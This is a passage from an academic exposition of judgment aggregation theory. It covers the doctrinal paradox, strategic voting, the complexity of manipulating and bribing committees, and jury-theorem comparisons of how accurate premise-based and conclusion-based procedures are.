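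10 × (n²ε)^(1/5)

of them. This bound is weak for all but the smallest groups. To guarantee that a rule for 101 members agrees with one on the list in 90% of profiles, it requires the rule to contradict itself in no more than about one profile in 100 trillion. A large group could still hope for a useful rule with a contradiction in one profile in a million.

Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) showed in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* that if a group applies the same rule to p, q and "p and q" and rarely contradicts itself, the rule must be close to an oligarchy or to always giving the same answer. How rare the contradictions must be does not depend on the size of the group.

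For example, in a large group with equally likely views, about half the members accept p, half accept q, and a quarter accept both. If the threshold for acceptance is 20%, the group almost always accepts p, q and "p and q", and if it is 60%, the group almost always rejects all three. Both rules are nearly always consistent, but only because they hardly respond to the votes. With a threshold of 40%, the group almost always accepts both p and q but rejects "p and q", which is inconsistent.

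These results assume that all combinations of views are equally likely, which Nehama calls unrealistic. Filmus reports that Alekseev and Filmus later extended the result to every agenda of yes-or-no questions and to any probabilities that give every consistent judgment set some chance of occurring. Members must still form their views independently and with the same probabilities, and the tolerance depends on those probabilities.

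Filmus's own paper is about groups that sort objects into categories without leaving any category empty, such as a firm that assigns employees to departments and needs someone in each. If the group votes on each employee separately and almost never leaves a department empty, then either some employee's assignment is nearly fixed in advance or one member's opinion nearly always decides the outcome. That member's choices may be relabelled so that, for example, everyone they put in sales goes to accounts. The result holds except when there are only two employees and two departments.

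Tolerating rare contradictions therefore gives a group almost nothing it couldn't already have. A group that uses the premise-based procedure must instead tolerate an occasional verdict that its members reject.

### Does agreement for conflicting reasons count?

How bad it is to override a unanimous group depends on why the members agree. Mongin blames the impossibility on the demand for unanimity. As Mongin argued in the case for atomic premises, independence is hard to justify for compound propositions. It is more reasonable for atomic propositions, which have no parts for the group to consider. If the group keeps independence for atomic propositions and rejects dictatorship, it must give up unanimity preservation.

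Mongin compares the problem to other cases of "spurious unanimity", in which people agree on a conclusion but disagree about the reasons for it. In the table for "p or q or r", each member accepts the conclusion for a reason that the other two reject. If the group announced the conclusion, each of the three arguments it could offer would seem unsound to two-thirds of its members.

Endriss and colleagues take the opposite view, calling unanimity very fundamental and independence and neutrality much more debatable. There is a good practical case for their position. When the court orders compensation that none of its judges would have ordered, the defendant can fairly object that no judge thinks he should pay. With two premises, at least one judge could sign an opinion defending the whole verdict, but with three there may be no such judge. The court would then have to assemble its opinion from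 findings that no single judge accepts together.

It helps to ask whether the members would still agree on the conclusion if they changed their minds about their reasons. The technicians would, because each of them knows that the system has a fault. One who learned that component 1 was working would look for the fault elsewhere. The votes on the components leave out this knowledge, so the group should not override the technicians' agreement.

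A tenure committee is different. Suppose one member objects only to the candidate's research, another only to her teaching, and a third only to her service. All three would refuse tenure, but each would grant it if persuaded on one criterion, which the other two already think she meets. Their shared conclusion adds no evidence about the candidate beyond their views on the three criteria, so the case for overriding it is much stronger here, especially if the university has promised to decide by those criteria. Mongin's objection seems right for conclusions that members reach only through the premises, but it doesn't justify ignoring agreement that has a separate basis.

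Kornhauser and Sager's point about the racing stewards also applies to the committee. Once the members have seen the votes on the criteria, each knows that two colleagues disagree with the one objection that matters to them, which is a reason to reconsider it. If even one member drops their objection, the committee is no longer unanimous against the candidate. If all three keep their objections after a full discussion, their agreement is harder to dismiss as an accident.

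The committee could adopt a rule that a unanimous conclusion always stands. To stay consistent, it would have to find the candidate deficient in research, teaching or service, although she passed on each by two votes to one. Because the margins are identical, the committee could not use the votes to decide which of the three to overturn. It could also refuse tenure without naming a deficiency, but then it could not tell the candidate which criterion she had failed.

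## Strategic voting on the premises

The procedure treats each member's votes as honest, but in the contract case judge 2 can get the verdict she thinks is right by misreporting her view. She believes that there was a contract but no breach, so the defendant is not liable. If all three judges vote honestly, the court finds both a contract and a breach and holds him liable. If she joins judge 3 in voting against the contract, the court finds by two to one that there was no contract, and the defendant wins.

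| | Contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 2's real view | yes | no | no |
| Court's verdict if everyone is honest | yes | yes | yes |
| Court's verdict if judge 2 votes against p | no | yes | no |

Judge 3 could do the same by voting against the breach. Judge 1 already has the verdict she wants.

If judge 2 votes honestly, the court agrees with her about the contract. If she lies, the court agrees with her about liability but contradicts her actual views on both the contract and the breach. Whether she is better off lying depends on how much she cares about each question.

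### Opportunities and incentives

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List therefore distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to do so. A member has an opportunity to manipulate the verdict on a proposition if the group's verdict differs from her own judgment when she votes honestly, and she could make the two match by submitting a different judgment set. Judge 2 has such an opportunity on liability, which we can establish from the rule and the profile alone.

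To establish that she has an incentive, we also need to know what she wants, and people don't always want a group to accept what they themselves believe. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but whose taxes will rise if the group says so. If the group denied it, the owner might have an opportunity to correct the verdict, but would have no incentive to take it. (Even members who all want the group to find the truth can have reasons to vote strategically, but the members considered here want different results.)

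Dietrich and List proved that a rule that works for every profile gives no opportunities for manipulation on a set of propositions exactly when it is independent and monotonic on that set. Independence means that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' votes on that proposition, which also restricts what an agenda setter can do. Monotonicity means that a member's vote against her own view on a proposition can't help that view win.

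Without monotonicity, a member can sometimes bring the group's judgment on a proposition into line with their own by lying about that same proposition. Under the odd-number rule, for example, the court denies the contract because two judges, an even number, accept it. If judge 1, one of the two, pretended to reject it, only one judge would accept it and the court would accept it as well.

The second court from the first section, where judges 2 and 3 reject both premises, shows why independence is necessary. It has the same votes on liability as the running case but the opposite premise-based verdict. If we replace the running case's judgment sets with the second court's, one judge at a time, the verdict flips as soon as judge 2 switches to rejecting both premises. She opposes liability before and after the switch, so in the running case she disagrees with the verdict and can reverse it by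 submitting her judgment set from the second court. The same argument shows that manipulation is possible wherever independence fails.

The premise-based procedure decides each premise by majority vote, which is independent and monotonic. A judge therefore cannot make the court agree with her about the contract or the breach by lying, though she can make it agree with her about the conclusion, liability. The conclusion-based procedure does not have this weakness if the court reports only its verdict on liability, because each judge then casts a single vote on the only question the court answers.

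Switching to another complete and consistent rule rarely prevents manipulation. Dietrich and List proved that if the agenda also includes the legal doctrine, read as an ordinary "if and only if", only a dictatorship works for every profile, always gives a complete and consistent result, leaves no verdict fixed in advance, and offers no opportunities for manipulation. This is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that every non-dictatorial method of electing one of three or more candidates is sometimes open to strategic voting. If the court takes the doctrine as fixed and leaves it off the agenda, the veto rule also meets all four conditions, and it cannot be manipulated because it is independent and monotonic. However, it lets a judge block a finding for the plaintiff without lying.

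### Caring about the reasons or the outcome

Dietrich and List distinguish reason-oriented members, who care only that the group's verdicts on the premises match their own, from outcome-oriented members, who care only about the conclusion. A procedure is strategy-proof for a member if an honest vote always gives that member a result at least as good as any lie would, whatever the others do. The premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented members but not for outcome-oriented members, as judge 2's example shows.

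Either attitude can be reasonable. An appellate judge may care more about the finding on the contract than about who wins, because the finding will guide later cases. A professor who doesn't want to work with a colleague for another thirty years may not mind which criterion the committee records as the reason for refusing tenure. According to Dietrich and List, supporters of deliberative democracy often expect people who deliberate together to be reason-oriented, while economists tend to assume that they are outcome-oriented. Which assumption is right for a given group is an empirical question.

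The possibility of strategic voting weakens one argument for the premise-based procedure. Advocates such as Pettit want groups to decide on the basis of reasons that the members have settled together. Voting on the premises achieves this if members vote honestly, but the procedure gives them no reason to do so unless they already care about the premises for their own sake.

### When everyone votes strategically

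Suppose all three judges are outcome-oriented. Judge 1 wants the defendant held liable, so she votes yes on both premises. Judges 2 and 3 want him to win, so they vote no on both.

| | Vote on p | Vote on q | Verdict on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | |
| Judge 2 | no | no | |
| Judge 3 | no | no | |
| Court | no | no | not liable |

These ballots are weakly dominant strategies, which means that no other ballot ever gives the judge a better outcome, and each alternative sometimes gives her a worse one. Judge 2 opposes liability, and a vote against a premise can only make liability less likely. If she honestly votes yes on the contract, the court finds the defendant liable whenever the other two judges split on the contract and both accept the breach, as they do here.

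The court now reaches the same verdict as it would have by voting directly on liability. Everyone who accepts the conclusion votes for every premise, and everyone who rejects it votes against every premise, so each premise gets as many votes as the conclusion has supporters. Dietrich and List proved that the two procedures are strategically equivalent for outcome-oriented members whenever the conclusion requires all of the premises or any one of them is enough. They call this surprising because most writers treat the procedures as opposites.

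The department refused the award for outstanding research or outstanding teaching when its three members voted honestly. If the members are outcome-oriented, the two who favour the award vote yes on both premises, and the department grants it.

When members vote strategically in this way, the procedure no longer overrides their conclusions. If all three members of a committee would refuse tenure, each because of a different criterion, they vote no on all three criteria and their unanimous view prevails. But the group's findings are no longer a reliable record of what its members think. The court in the table announces that there was neither a contract nor a breach, although two of its three judges believe there was a contract, two believe there was a breach, and none rejects both. A later court that relied on these findings would be relying on insincere votes. A group in this position might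 do better to vote on the conclusion and publish no reasons.

The two procedures are equivalent in the sense that they produce the same outcome when members play weakly dominant strategies, but other ballots can also be stable. If all three judges voted yes on both premises, no judge could change the verdict alone, and the defendant would be liable against the wishes of two judges. For some conclusions, members have no dominant strategy. Suppose a committee member wants the German parliament and government to be in the same city but doesn't mind which city. Her best vote on moving either one depends on whether the other will move.

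### Mixed motives and limited information

Most people probably care about both the reasons and the outcome. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, show that the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof if members care equally about every question and there is a single conclusion, which requires either all of the premises or at least one of them. A lie that changes the verdict on a premise replaces a verdict the liar agrees with by one she disagrees with, so she loses at least one agreement on the premises and gains at most one on the conclusion. Judge 2 breaks even, since the court agrees with her on one question out of three whether or not she lies.

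A voter who cares more about the conclusion than about a premise has reason to lie about that premise, but only if she knows the lie will work. Terzopoulou and Endriss illustrate this with a five-member tenure committee that grants tenure if a majority finds the candidate excellent on each of three criteria.

| | Research | Teaching | Service | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | no | yes | no |
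| Bob | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carol | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deniz | no | no | no | no |
| Enrique | no | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based verdict | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Alice opposes tenure. If she knows how the others will vote, she can block it by voting no on research, which would otherwise pass three to two. Voting no on service would not block tenure, because service would still pass.

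Now suppose she doesn't know how the others will vote. If she cares only about the tenure decision, she can vote no on all three criteria. This sometimes blocks tenure and never helps the candidate, so she still has a reason to lie. But suppose she also cares a little about the minutes recording the right findings. The committee might reject the candidate's teaching anyway, and then lying about research could make a correct finding wrong without changing the tenure decision.

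Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that members lie only if they are certain the result will be no worse for them and think it might be better. Under this assumption, Alice votes honestly, and withholding a negligible amount of information is enough to make the procedure strategy-proof for members like her.

Whether Alice should lie depends heavily on the assumption about risk. Suppose blocking tenure is worth ten times as much to her as a correct finding on research. Her vote on research matters only if the other four members split evenly on it. In that case, if she lies, she loses one unit for the wrong finding and gains ten if teaching and service both pass. If she is willing to gamble, she should lie as long as she thinks the chance that both will pass is above one in ten. A secret ballot would make it harder for her to judge the odds, but committees usually discuss a case before voting,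 and by the end most members can guess what the others think.

### How hard it is to find a successful lie

With several conclusions, a lie about one premise can change more than one of them in the liar's favour, so even members who care equally about every question may gain from lying. In *Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Judgment Aggregation for Premise-Based Quota Rules*, Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues give an example with premises a, b, c and d and the conclusions "a or b", "b or c", "a or c" and "b or d". Judge 1 accepts only a and b, judge 2 accepts nothing, and judge 3 accepts a, c and d. If all three are honest, only premise a passes, and the group rejects "b or c" and "b or d". Judge 3 accepts both of these conclusions, so she disagrees with the group on four questions, including c and d. If she pretends to accept b, it passes along with all four conclusions, and she disagrees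 with the group on only three questions, b, c and d.

In an example of this size, she can find the lie by trying all 16 ballots, but a large agenda has too many ballots to try. Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether a member can bring the result closer to her real judgment set by submitting a false one is NP-complete. They assume that she knows everyone else's votes and wants to minimize the distance between the result and her own judgment set. As in their analysis of the procedure's speed, the premises are the atomic propositions.

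The problem is in NP because a proposed lie is easy to check. A computer can verify that the false judgment set is complete and consistent, work out the result with and without the lie, and compare the two distances.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Endriss and colleagues start from the satisfiability problem: given a formula φ (phi), can any combination of answers to its variables make it true? They turn φ into a group of three in which member 3 can manipulate the result exactly when φ can be true. The construction has these steps:

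1. Take the m variables of φ as premises, p₁ to pₘ, and add two more premises, q₁ and q₂.
2. Take "q₁ or (φ and q₂)" as the conclusion, and put m + 2 copies of it on the agenda, each worded slightly differently but logically equivalent.
3. Let members 1 and 2 disagree on every premise except q₁, which both reject. Member 3 then decides every premise except q₁, which fails whatever she does.
4. Let member 3 accept all the variables of φ and q₁, but reject q₂. She therefore accepts the conclusion.

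If she votes honestly, q₁, q₂ and all the copies of the conclusion are rejected. The result differs from her judgment set on q₁ and on the m + 2 copies, a distance of m + 3. She cannot get q₁ accepted, so she can get the conclusion accepted only by making "φ and q₂" true.

If some combination of answers makes φ true, member 3 can report that combination and vote yes on q₂, and every copy of the conclusion passes. At worst, the group then disagrees with her on all m + 2 premises, which is one disagreement fewer than before. If φ can't be true, the copies fail whatever she reports. She can't get q₁ accepted either, so her distance never falls below m + 3 and she can't do better than vote honestly. The number of copies matters because it makes agreement on the conclusion outweigh disagreement on all the premises.

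For example, let φ be "(p₁ or p₂) and not p₁", which is true only if p₁ is false and p₂ is true. Since m is 2, there are four copies of the conclusion.

| | p₁ | p₂ | q₁ | q₂ | Conclusion (four copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Member 2 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Member 3, honest | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Result | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Member 3, lying | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
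| Result after the lie | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Member 3's lie reduces the distance between the result and her real judgment set from 5 to 3. She found the lie by identifying the one combination of truth values that makes φ true. With 50 variables, there would be about a quadrillion combinations to consider, and a fast general method for finding such lies would also be a fast general method for solving satisfiability.

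### How much protection this gives

Researchers in this field often count such hardness as an advantage, since a group wants a rule that is easy to use but hard to manipulate. Endriss and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. The theorem concerns the worst case on large agendas. A judge in the contract case has only four possible ballots and can compare them by hand. An outcome-oriented member facing a single conclusion such as "p and q and r" has a dominant strategy, so she doesn't need to compare ballots at all. A member may also find a lie that helps her without knowing whether a better one exists.

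The theorem also rules out a fast general method only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. Even then, an NP-complete problem need not take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT does. 3-SAT is a version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables, n. A computer can rewrite the search for a lie as a 3-SAT problem roughly as long as the agenda, so the method also speeds up manipulation on very large agendas.

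Hardness also depends on the form of the conclusions. Many results use long or complicated formulas, but a real committee's conclusions might be as simple as "the investment is risky if the product is unmarketable or unprofitable". Bredereck and Luo (2024), in *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas*, studied such simple agendas, with members who want the smallest possible distance. If every conclusion has the form "p or q", a computer can find a successful lie in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard again if the conclusions have the form "p or q or r", or if they have two premises each and some contain negated premises. Swapping yes and no turns "or" into "and", so under majority voting the problem is also easy when every conclusion has the form of the court's "p and q".

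The difficulty of manipulation also depends on what the member wants. Baumeister and colleagues showed that if she wants particular conclusions, which may be arbitrarily complicated, it is NP-complete to decide whether she can get them all, even with three judges and any uniform quota for the premises. If she wants the group to adopt her entire judgment set, insincere voting can't help her, because she would need to win every premise and can't win a premise by voting against her own view of it.

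A liar who wants to avoid suspicion may change only a few answers, which shortens the search. With 100 premises, there are 166,750 ways to change one, two or three of them, and a computer can try them all. Allowing up to five changes raises the number to about 79 million.

### Bribery and control

An outsider may also try to influence the result. *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, by Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, distinguishes bribery, which is paying members to change their votes, from control, which is changing who gets to vote.

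A briber might buy single answers or whole ballots. Suppose a nine-member group is voting on three premises, which have four, three and four supporters, and a briber wants all three to pass. If the briber buys single answers, they only have to add up the missing votes. The premises are one, two and one vote short of a majority, so the briber needs four answers. If the briber buys whole ballots, two members may be enough, provided that both reject the second premise and at least one of them rejects each of the others. In a large group with many premises, finding the smallest set of members to bribe is NP-hard, even if there are no conclusions.

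When there are conclusions and the briber cares about only some of the questions, buying single answers becomes NP-hard too, even with three judges. Bredereck and Luo found that buying whole ballots to bring the result closer to a target stays NP-hard when every conclusion has the form "p or q". For such agendas, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of judges the briber can afford is fixed.

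Control can be legitimate. Parties to an international arbitration may choose several arbitrators instead of one for a complicated case, and may challenge an arbitrator who seems biased. Lawyers in American jury trials can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. But a party can also use these powers to get a friendlier panel. Baumeister and colleagues studied adding, deleting and replacing judges, and proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any of these would bring the result closer to a given target.

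Their proof for adding judges works even when the agenda contains only premises. In a small version, three judges vote on seven questions. The first question has one supporter and each of the other six has two. A chair who wants all seven to pass may add up to two judges from a pool in which everyone accepts the first question and exactly three of the other six. Adding one judge isn't enough, because the first question would have only two votes out of four, which is not a majority. With two more judges, every question needs three votes out of five. The first question gets them, but each of the other six needs one more supporter, so the two new judges must together accept all six. In larger versions, the chair has to find judges who together accept each question other than the first exactly once, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

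A chair can also influence the outcome without changing the panel's membership, by assigning different judges to different questions. Baumeister and colleagues call this control by bundling judges and compare it to committees of the European Union whose subcommittees vote on separate issues. They proved that finding a suitable division is NP-hard in general, but it can be obvious on a small panel. In the contract case, a chair who wants the defendant held liable can ask judges 1 and 2 about the contract and judge 3 about the breach, and all three will answer yes. A chair who wants the defendant to win can swap the two questions, and judge 3 will answer that there was no contract.

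## Which procedure is more likely to be right

The members in the last section wanted different verdicts. But the questions of whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it have correct answers, so a court can also ask which procedure is more likely to reach the correct verdict. In the doctrinal paradox, at least one of the three majorities must be wrong. Which one is most likely to be wrong depends on how reliable the judges are.

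### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows why a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number of people, at least three, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability c, which is above one half but below one, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Similarly, when independent and fairly reliable witnesses disagree, it makes sense to believe the side with more witnesses.

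The probability that exactly k of n members are right is C(n, k) cᵏ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Adding this up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n gives M, the probability that the majority is right. For three members,

M = c³ + 3c²(1 − c).

If each member is right 60% of the time, M is 0.648 with three members, 0.753 with 11, and about 0.98 with 101.

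### Two premises and three members

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used the theorem to compare the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Their shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, sets out the model with a tenure committee, but the model fits the contract case equally well. The conclusion is true only if both premises, p and q, are true. The premises are equally likely to be true, and whether one is true has no bearing on the other. Every member has the same competence c on both premises, whether a premise is true or false, and a mistake on one premise doesn't make a mistake on the other more likely.

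Under the premise-based procedure, the group reaches the right conclusion in the following cases:

- If both premises are true, both majorities must be right, which has probability M².
- If only one is true, the group errs only by accepting both. It must then be right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has probability M(1 − M).
- If neither is true, the group errs only if both majorities are wrong, which has probability (1 − M)².

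The same reasoning with c in place of M gives the probability v that one member's own conclusion is right. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote on a single question with competence v, so we put v in place of c in the formula for M. For three members with competence 0.6, the results are:

| True premises | Premise-based procedure is right | One member's conclusion is right (v) | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
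|---|---|---|---|
| Both | M² = 0.420 | c² = 0.36 | 0.295 |
| One | 1 − M(1 − M) = 0.772 | 1 − c(1 − c) = 0.76 | 0.855 |
| Neither | 1 − (1 − M)² = 0.876 | 1 − (1 − c)² = 0.84 | 0.931 |

The premise-based procedure is more likely than the conclusion-based one to be right when the conclusion is true, and less likely when it is false. If the four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, the middle row counts twice, because either premise could be the true one. The average probability of being right is then 0.710 for the premise-based procedure and 0.734 for the conclusion-based one.

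Neither figure is impressive, because the conclusion is false in three of the four combinations, so a court that always ruled for the defendant would be right 75% of the time. At this level of competence, the conclusion-based procedure has the better average mostly because it leads to more rulings for the defendant.

With three members, the two procedures disagree only in the doctrinal paradox, where each premise passes by two votes to one. One yes and one no cancel out, so the vote on each premise is as much evidence as one judge's yes. If the premises were as likely to be true as false beforehand, each is now 60% likely to be true, and the chance that both are is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The court that finds the defendant liable in our running case is therefore wrong 64% of the time.

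By the same calculation, the premise-based procedure does better when c² is above one half, which means c must be above about 0.707. The required competence is lower if the premises have a high prior probability. At competence 0.6, the premise-based procedure has the better average once each premise has a prior probability above about 62%.

Bovens and Rabinowicz found more generally that the premise-based procedure is usually more accurate, but the conclusion-based one can be better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are unlikely to be true. At competence 0.6, with all four combinations of true and false premises equally likely, the conclusion-based procedure is more accurate for groups of up to nine members. With 11 members, the premise-based procedure reaches the right conclusion 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the conclusion-based procedure.

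### Two kinds of error

An average treats a wrong finding of liability and a wrong finding for the defendant as equally bad, and it depends on how often the conclusion is true. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, keep the two kinds of error apart. Their method comes from signal detection, where engineers compare how often a receiver picks up a real signal with how often it reports one that isn't there. These are some of their results for 11 members:

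| Competence | Premise-based: accepts a true conclusion | Premise-based: accepts a false one | Conclusion-based: accepts a true conclusion | Conclusion-based: accepts a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56.8% | 18.6% | 16.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 85.0% | 7.2% | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 83.4% | 0.4% |

The figures for false conclusions apply when exactly one premise is true, which is when the group is most likely to accept a false conclusion.

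At competence 0.6, the conclusion-based procedure almost never accepts a false conclusion, but it also misses five out of six true ones. Alabert and Farré score a procedure by subtracting its rate of false acceptances from its rate of true acceptances and halving the result, so a court that always rules for the defendant scores zero. They proved that the premise-based procedure scores higher than the conclusion-based one for every odd group size from three up and every competence between one half and one.

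The result seems to conflict with the averages for three members because the two measures rest on different assumptions about how often the conclusion is true. Alabert and Farré's score gives equal weight to the case in which both premises are true and the case in which only one is, which amounts to assuming that the conclusion is true half the time. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's model with equally likely combinations, it is true a quarter of the time. Alabert and Farré say they have a complete solution to the paradox, though they admit that their way of measuring false acceptances is somewhat arbitrary. A court in which most claims fail would have reason to measure them differently.

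The ranking can also change if false acceptances are worse than false rejections, as in a criminal trial. With three members, if false acceptances get a weight w and false rejections 1 − w, the premise-based procedure is better exactly when competence is above w. So if convicting an innocent person is three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, w is 0.75, and three judges should vote on the premises only if each is right more than 75% of the time.

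For larger groups, Alabert and Farré add a compromise they call the path-by-path rule. The group accepts the conclusion if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject p and also outnumber those who reject q. Suppose three of seven members accept both premises, two accept only p and two accept only q. Two members reject each premise, so the group accepts the conclusion under the path-by-path rule, although it would reject it by four to three in a direct vote. In groups of three or five, the rule always gives the same result as a direct vote.

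With 11 members and false acceptances three times as bad as false rejections, this compromise is the best of the three rules at competence 0.6. The premise-based procedure is better than the compromise above about 0.64.

Raising members' competence helps more than adding members. Under the premise-based procedure, a group needs 95 members with competence 0.6 to accept a true conclusion at least 95% of the time. At competence 0.7 it needs 23, at 0.8 it needs 9, and at 0.9 it needs 5.

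### Large groups

The premise-based procedure has a clear advantage in large groups. If competence is above one half, the jury theorem applies to each premise separately, so the majority is almost certainly right on both premises and therefore on the conclusion.

The jury theorem doesn't always support the conclusion-based procedure, because a member's chance of judging the conclusion correctly can be below one half. When both premises are true, a member who judges each premise correctly with probability 0.6 accepts both only 36% of the time. As the group grows, the share of members who accept the conclusion approaches 36%, so a direct vote almost certainly rejects it. With 101 members, the premise-based procedure accepts the true conclusion about 96% of the time, and the conclusion-based procedure accepts it about 0.2% of the time.

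When the conclusion is false, members reject it at least 75% of the time, so a large group almost always rejects it too. The conclusion-based procedure therefore becomes reliable in large groups only if members are also more likely than not to accept a true conclusion. This requires c² to be above one half, so c must again be above about 0.707. Below this threshold, a large group that votes on the conclusion nearly always rejects it, which makes the group about as accurate as a court that always rules for the defendant. Alabert and Farré note that List's results on how often the procedures disagree have the same threshold.

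The competence members need for a direct vote on the conclusion to be reliable rises with the number of premises. If a true conclusion depends on three premises, a member who judges each premise correctly with probability c accepts it with probability c³, which is above one half only if c is above 0.794. The threshold is 0.871 for five premises and 0.933 for ten. A tenure committee with many criteria would need members who judge each one almost perfectly before a direct vote became reliable.

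For "p or q", the results are reversed. A member rejects the conclusion only if she rejects both premises. So when both premises are false, a large group whose members have competence below 0.707 wrongly accepts the conclusion in a direct vote.

Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, shows that under Condorcet's assumptions, the premise-based procedure's chance of a correct conclusion approaches certainty as the group grows, whatever the logical form of the conclusion, provided the premises settle it. The conclusion-based procedure needs an extra condition to guarantee this. Under majority voting, if a direct vote accepts "p and q", the premise-based procedure does too. The same holds for all conclusions that are true for only one combination of answers on the relevant premises, and for no others. For a conclusion such as "p and (q or r)", either procedure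 can accept when the other rejects, so neither is always more cautious.

### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reach the correct conclusion from false premises. Suppose there was a contract but no breach. A court that finds a breach but no contract is wrong about both premises, but correctly rules for the defendant. If the conclusion is "p if and only if q", being wrong about both premises always gives the correct conclusion. A large group will therefore probably be right even if each member is less than 50% likely to judge each premise correctly, because the group will probably get both premises wrong.

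Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. For the premise-based procedure, this means that both majorities are right about the premises, which has probability M² whichever premises are true. For the conclusion-based procedure, it means that a majority of members are each right about both premises. With three members and competence 0.6, the figures are:

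| | Right conclusion | Right for the right reasons | Right by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | 71.0% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
| Conclusion-based procedure | 73.4% | 29.5% | 43.9% |

The premise-based procedure is always more likely to be right for the right reasons. The conclusion-based procedure requires a single majority that is right about both p and q, while the premise-based procedure requires only a majority that is right about each, and different members can make up the two majorities. In a large group whose members' competence is between 0.5 and 0.707, the premise-based procedure is almost always right for the right reasons and the conclusion-based procedure almost never is.

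In the running case, a two-to-one vote for each premise makes it 36% likely that there was both a contract and a breach, 24% likely that there was only a contract, 24% likely that only the second premise is true, and 16% likely that neither is. The premise-based procedure therefore picks the most probable complete account of the case, while the conclusion-based procedure picks the more probable verdict, because the defendant wins on the other three accounts, which together are 64% likely.

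Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, think Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the premise-based procedure with too weak an alternative. The conclusion-based procedure counts as right for the right reasons only if more than half the members judge both premises correctly. If no view of the two premises has a majority, the comparison counts this as a failure. A fairer alternative would always give an answer, for example by adopting the most common judgment set and breaking ties in favour of the tied member who comes first on a list. With three members and competence 0.6, this rule is right about everything 39.2% of the time, which is much closer to the premise-based procedure's 42.0% than the conclusion-based procedure gets.

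Hartmann and Sprenger proved that, if competence is above one half, the premise-based procedure is more likely than any other unbiased rule to be right about every premise and the conclusion. A rule is unbiased if replacing a premise with its negation, in the question and in everyone's answers, reverses the group's verdict on that premise. This excludes rules that favour one side, such as one that always finds for the defendant.

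In outline, the proof starts with the case where all combinations of true and false premises are equally likely. The best guess is then the combination that makes the votes most probable. Because judgments on different premises are independent, this means following the majority on each premise, as the premise-based procedure does. An unbiased rule has the same chance of success whichever combination is true, so the premise-based procedure is also the best unbiased rule when some combinations are more likely than others.

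When a group reaches the right decision for a wrong reason, how much the error matters depends on what the group does with its reasons. In Hartmann and Sprenger's example, a city council may build a new harbour only if there is enough demand for it and it won't badly affect a nearby marine reserve. If the council rejects the plan for lack of demand and later learns that demand was high but the reserve would have suffered, the error has done little harm. But a rejected job applicant can contest a decision that rests on a false reason, even if she was unsuitable for a different reason. A journal referee who rejects a weak paper because of an error it doesn't contain may lose the editor's trust.

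Courts are in the second position, because they publish their reasons and a losing party can challenge them on appeal. But Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that not all of the conclusion-based procedure's successes should be dismissed as luck. Reliabilist philosophers hold that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable method. On that view, a small group that is right more often when it votes on the conclusion may know more by voting that way.

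### Giving members' conclusions some weight

In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009) study a family of distance-based rules that give members' votes on each premise a weight of 1 and their votes on the conclusion a weight of t. If t is 0, the rule is the premise-based procedure. If t is 1, every question counts equally, as under the distance-based rule described earlier. As t grows without limit, the rule becomes the conclusion-based procedure.

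For a conclusion that requires every premise, these rules reduce to a simple test. Each premise's total is its votes in favour minus its votes against, plus t times the same difference for the conclusion. The group accepts the conclusion if every premise's total is positive. Suppose three of the harbour council's seven members accept both premises, two accept only the first, and two accept only the second. Each premise leads by three votes and the conclusion trails by one, so each total is 3 − t. The council approves the harbour if t is below 3.

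In a large group where both premises are true, the test becomes

2c − 1 + t(2c² − 1) > 0.

The more weight t a large group gives to its members' conclusions, the more competent they have to be. Their competence must be above 0.5 if t is 0 and above 0.618 if t is 1, and the threshold approaches 0.707 as t grows. Hartmann and colleagues state these thresholds for any number of premises, but their proof assumes that a member with competence c accepts a true conclusion with probability c², which is correct only for two premises. With three premises, the threshold is about 0.682 if t is 1 and approaches about 0.794 as t grows.

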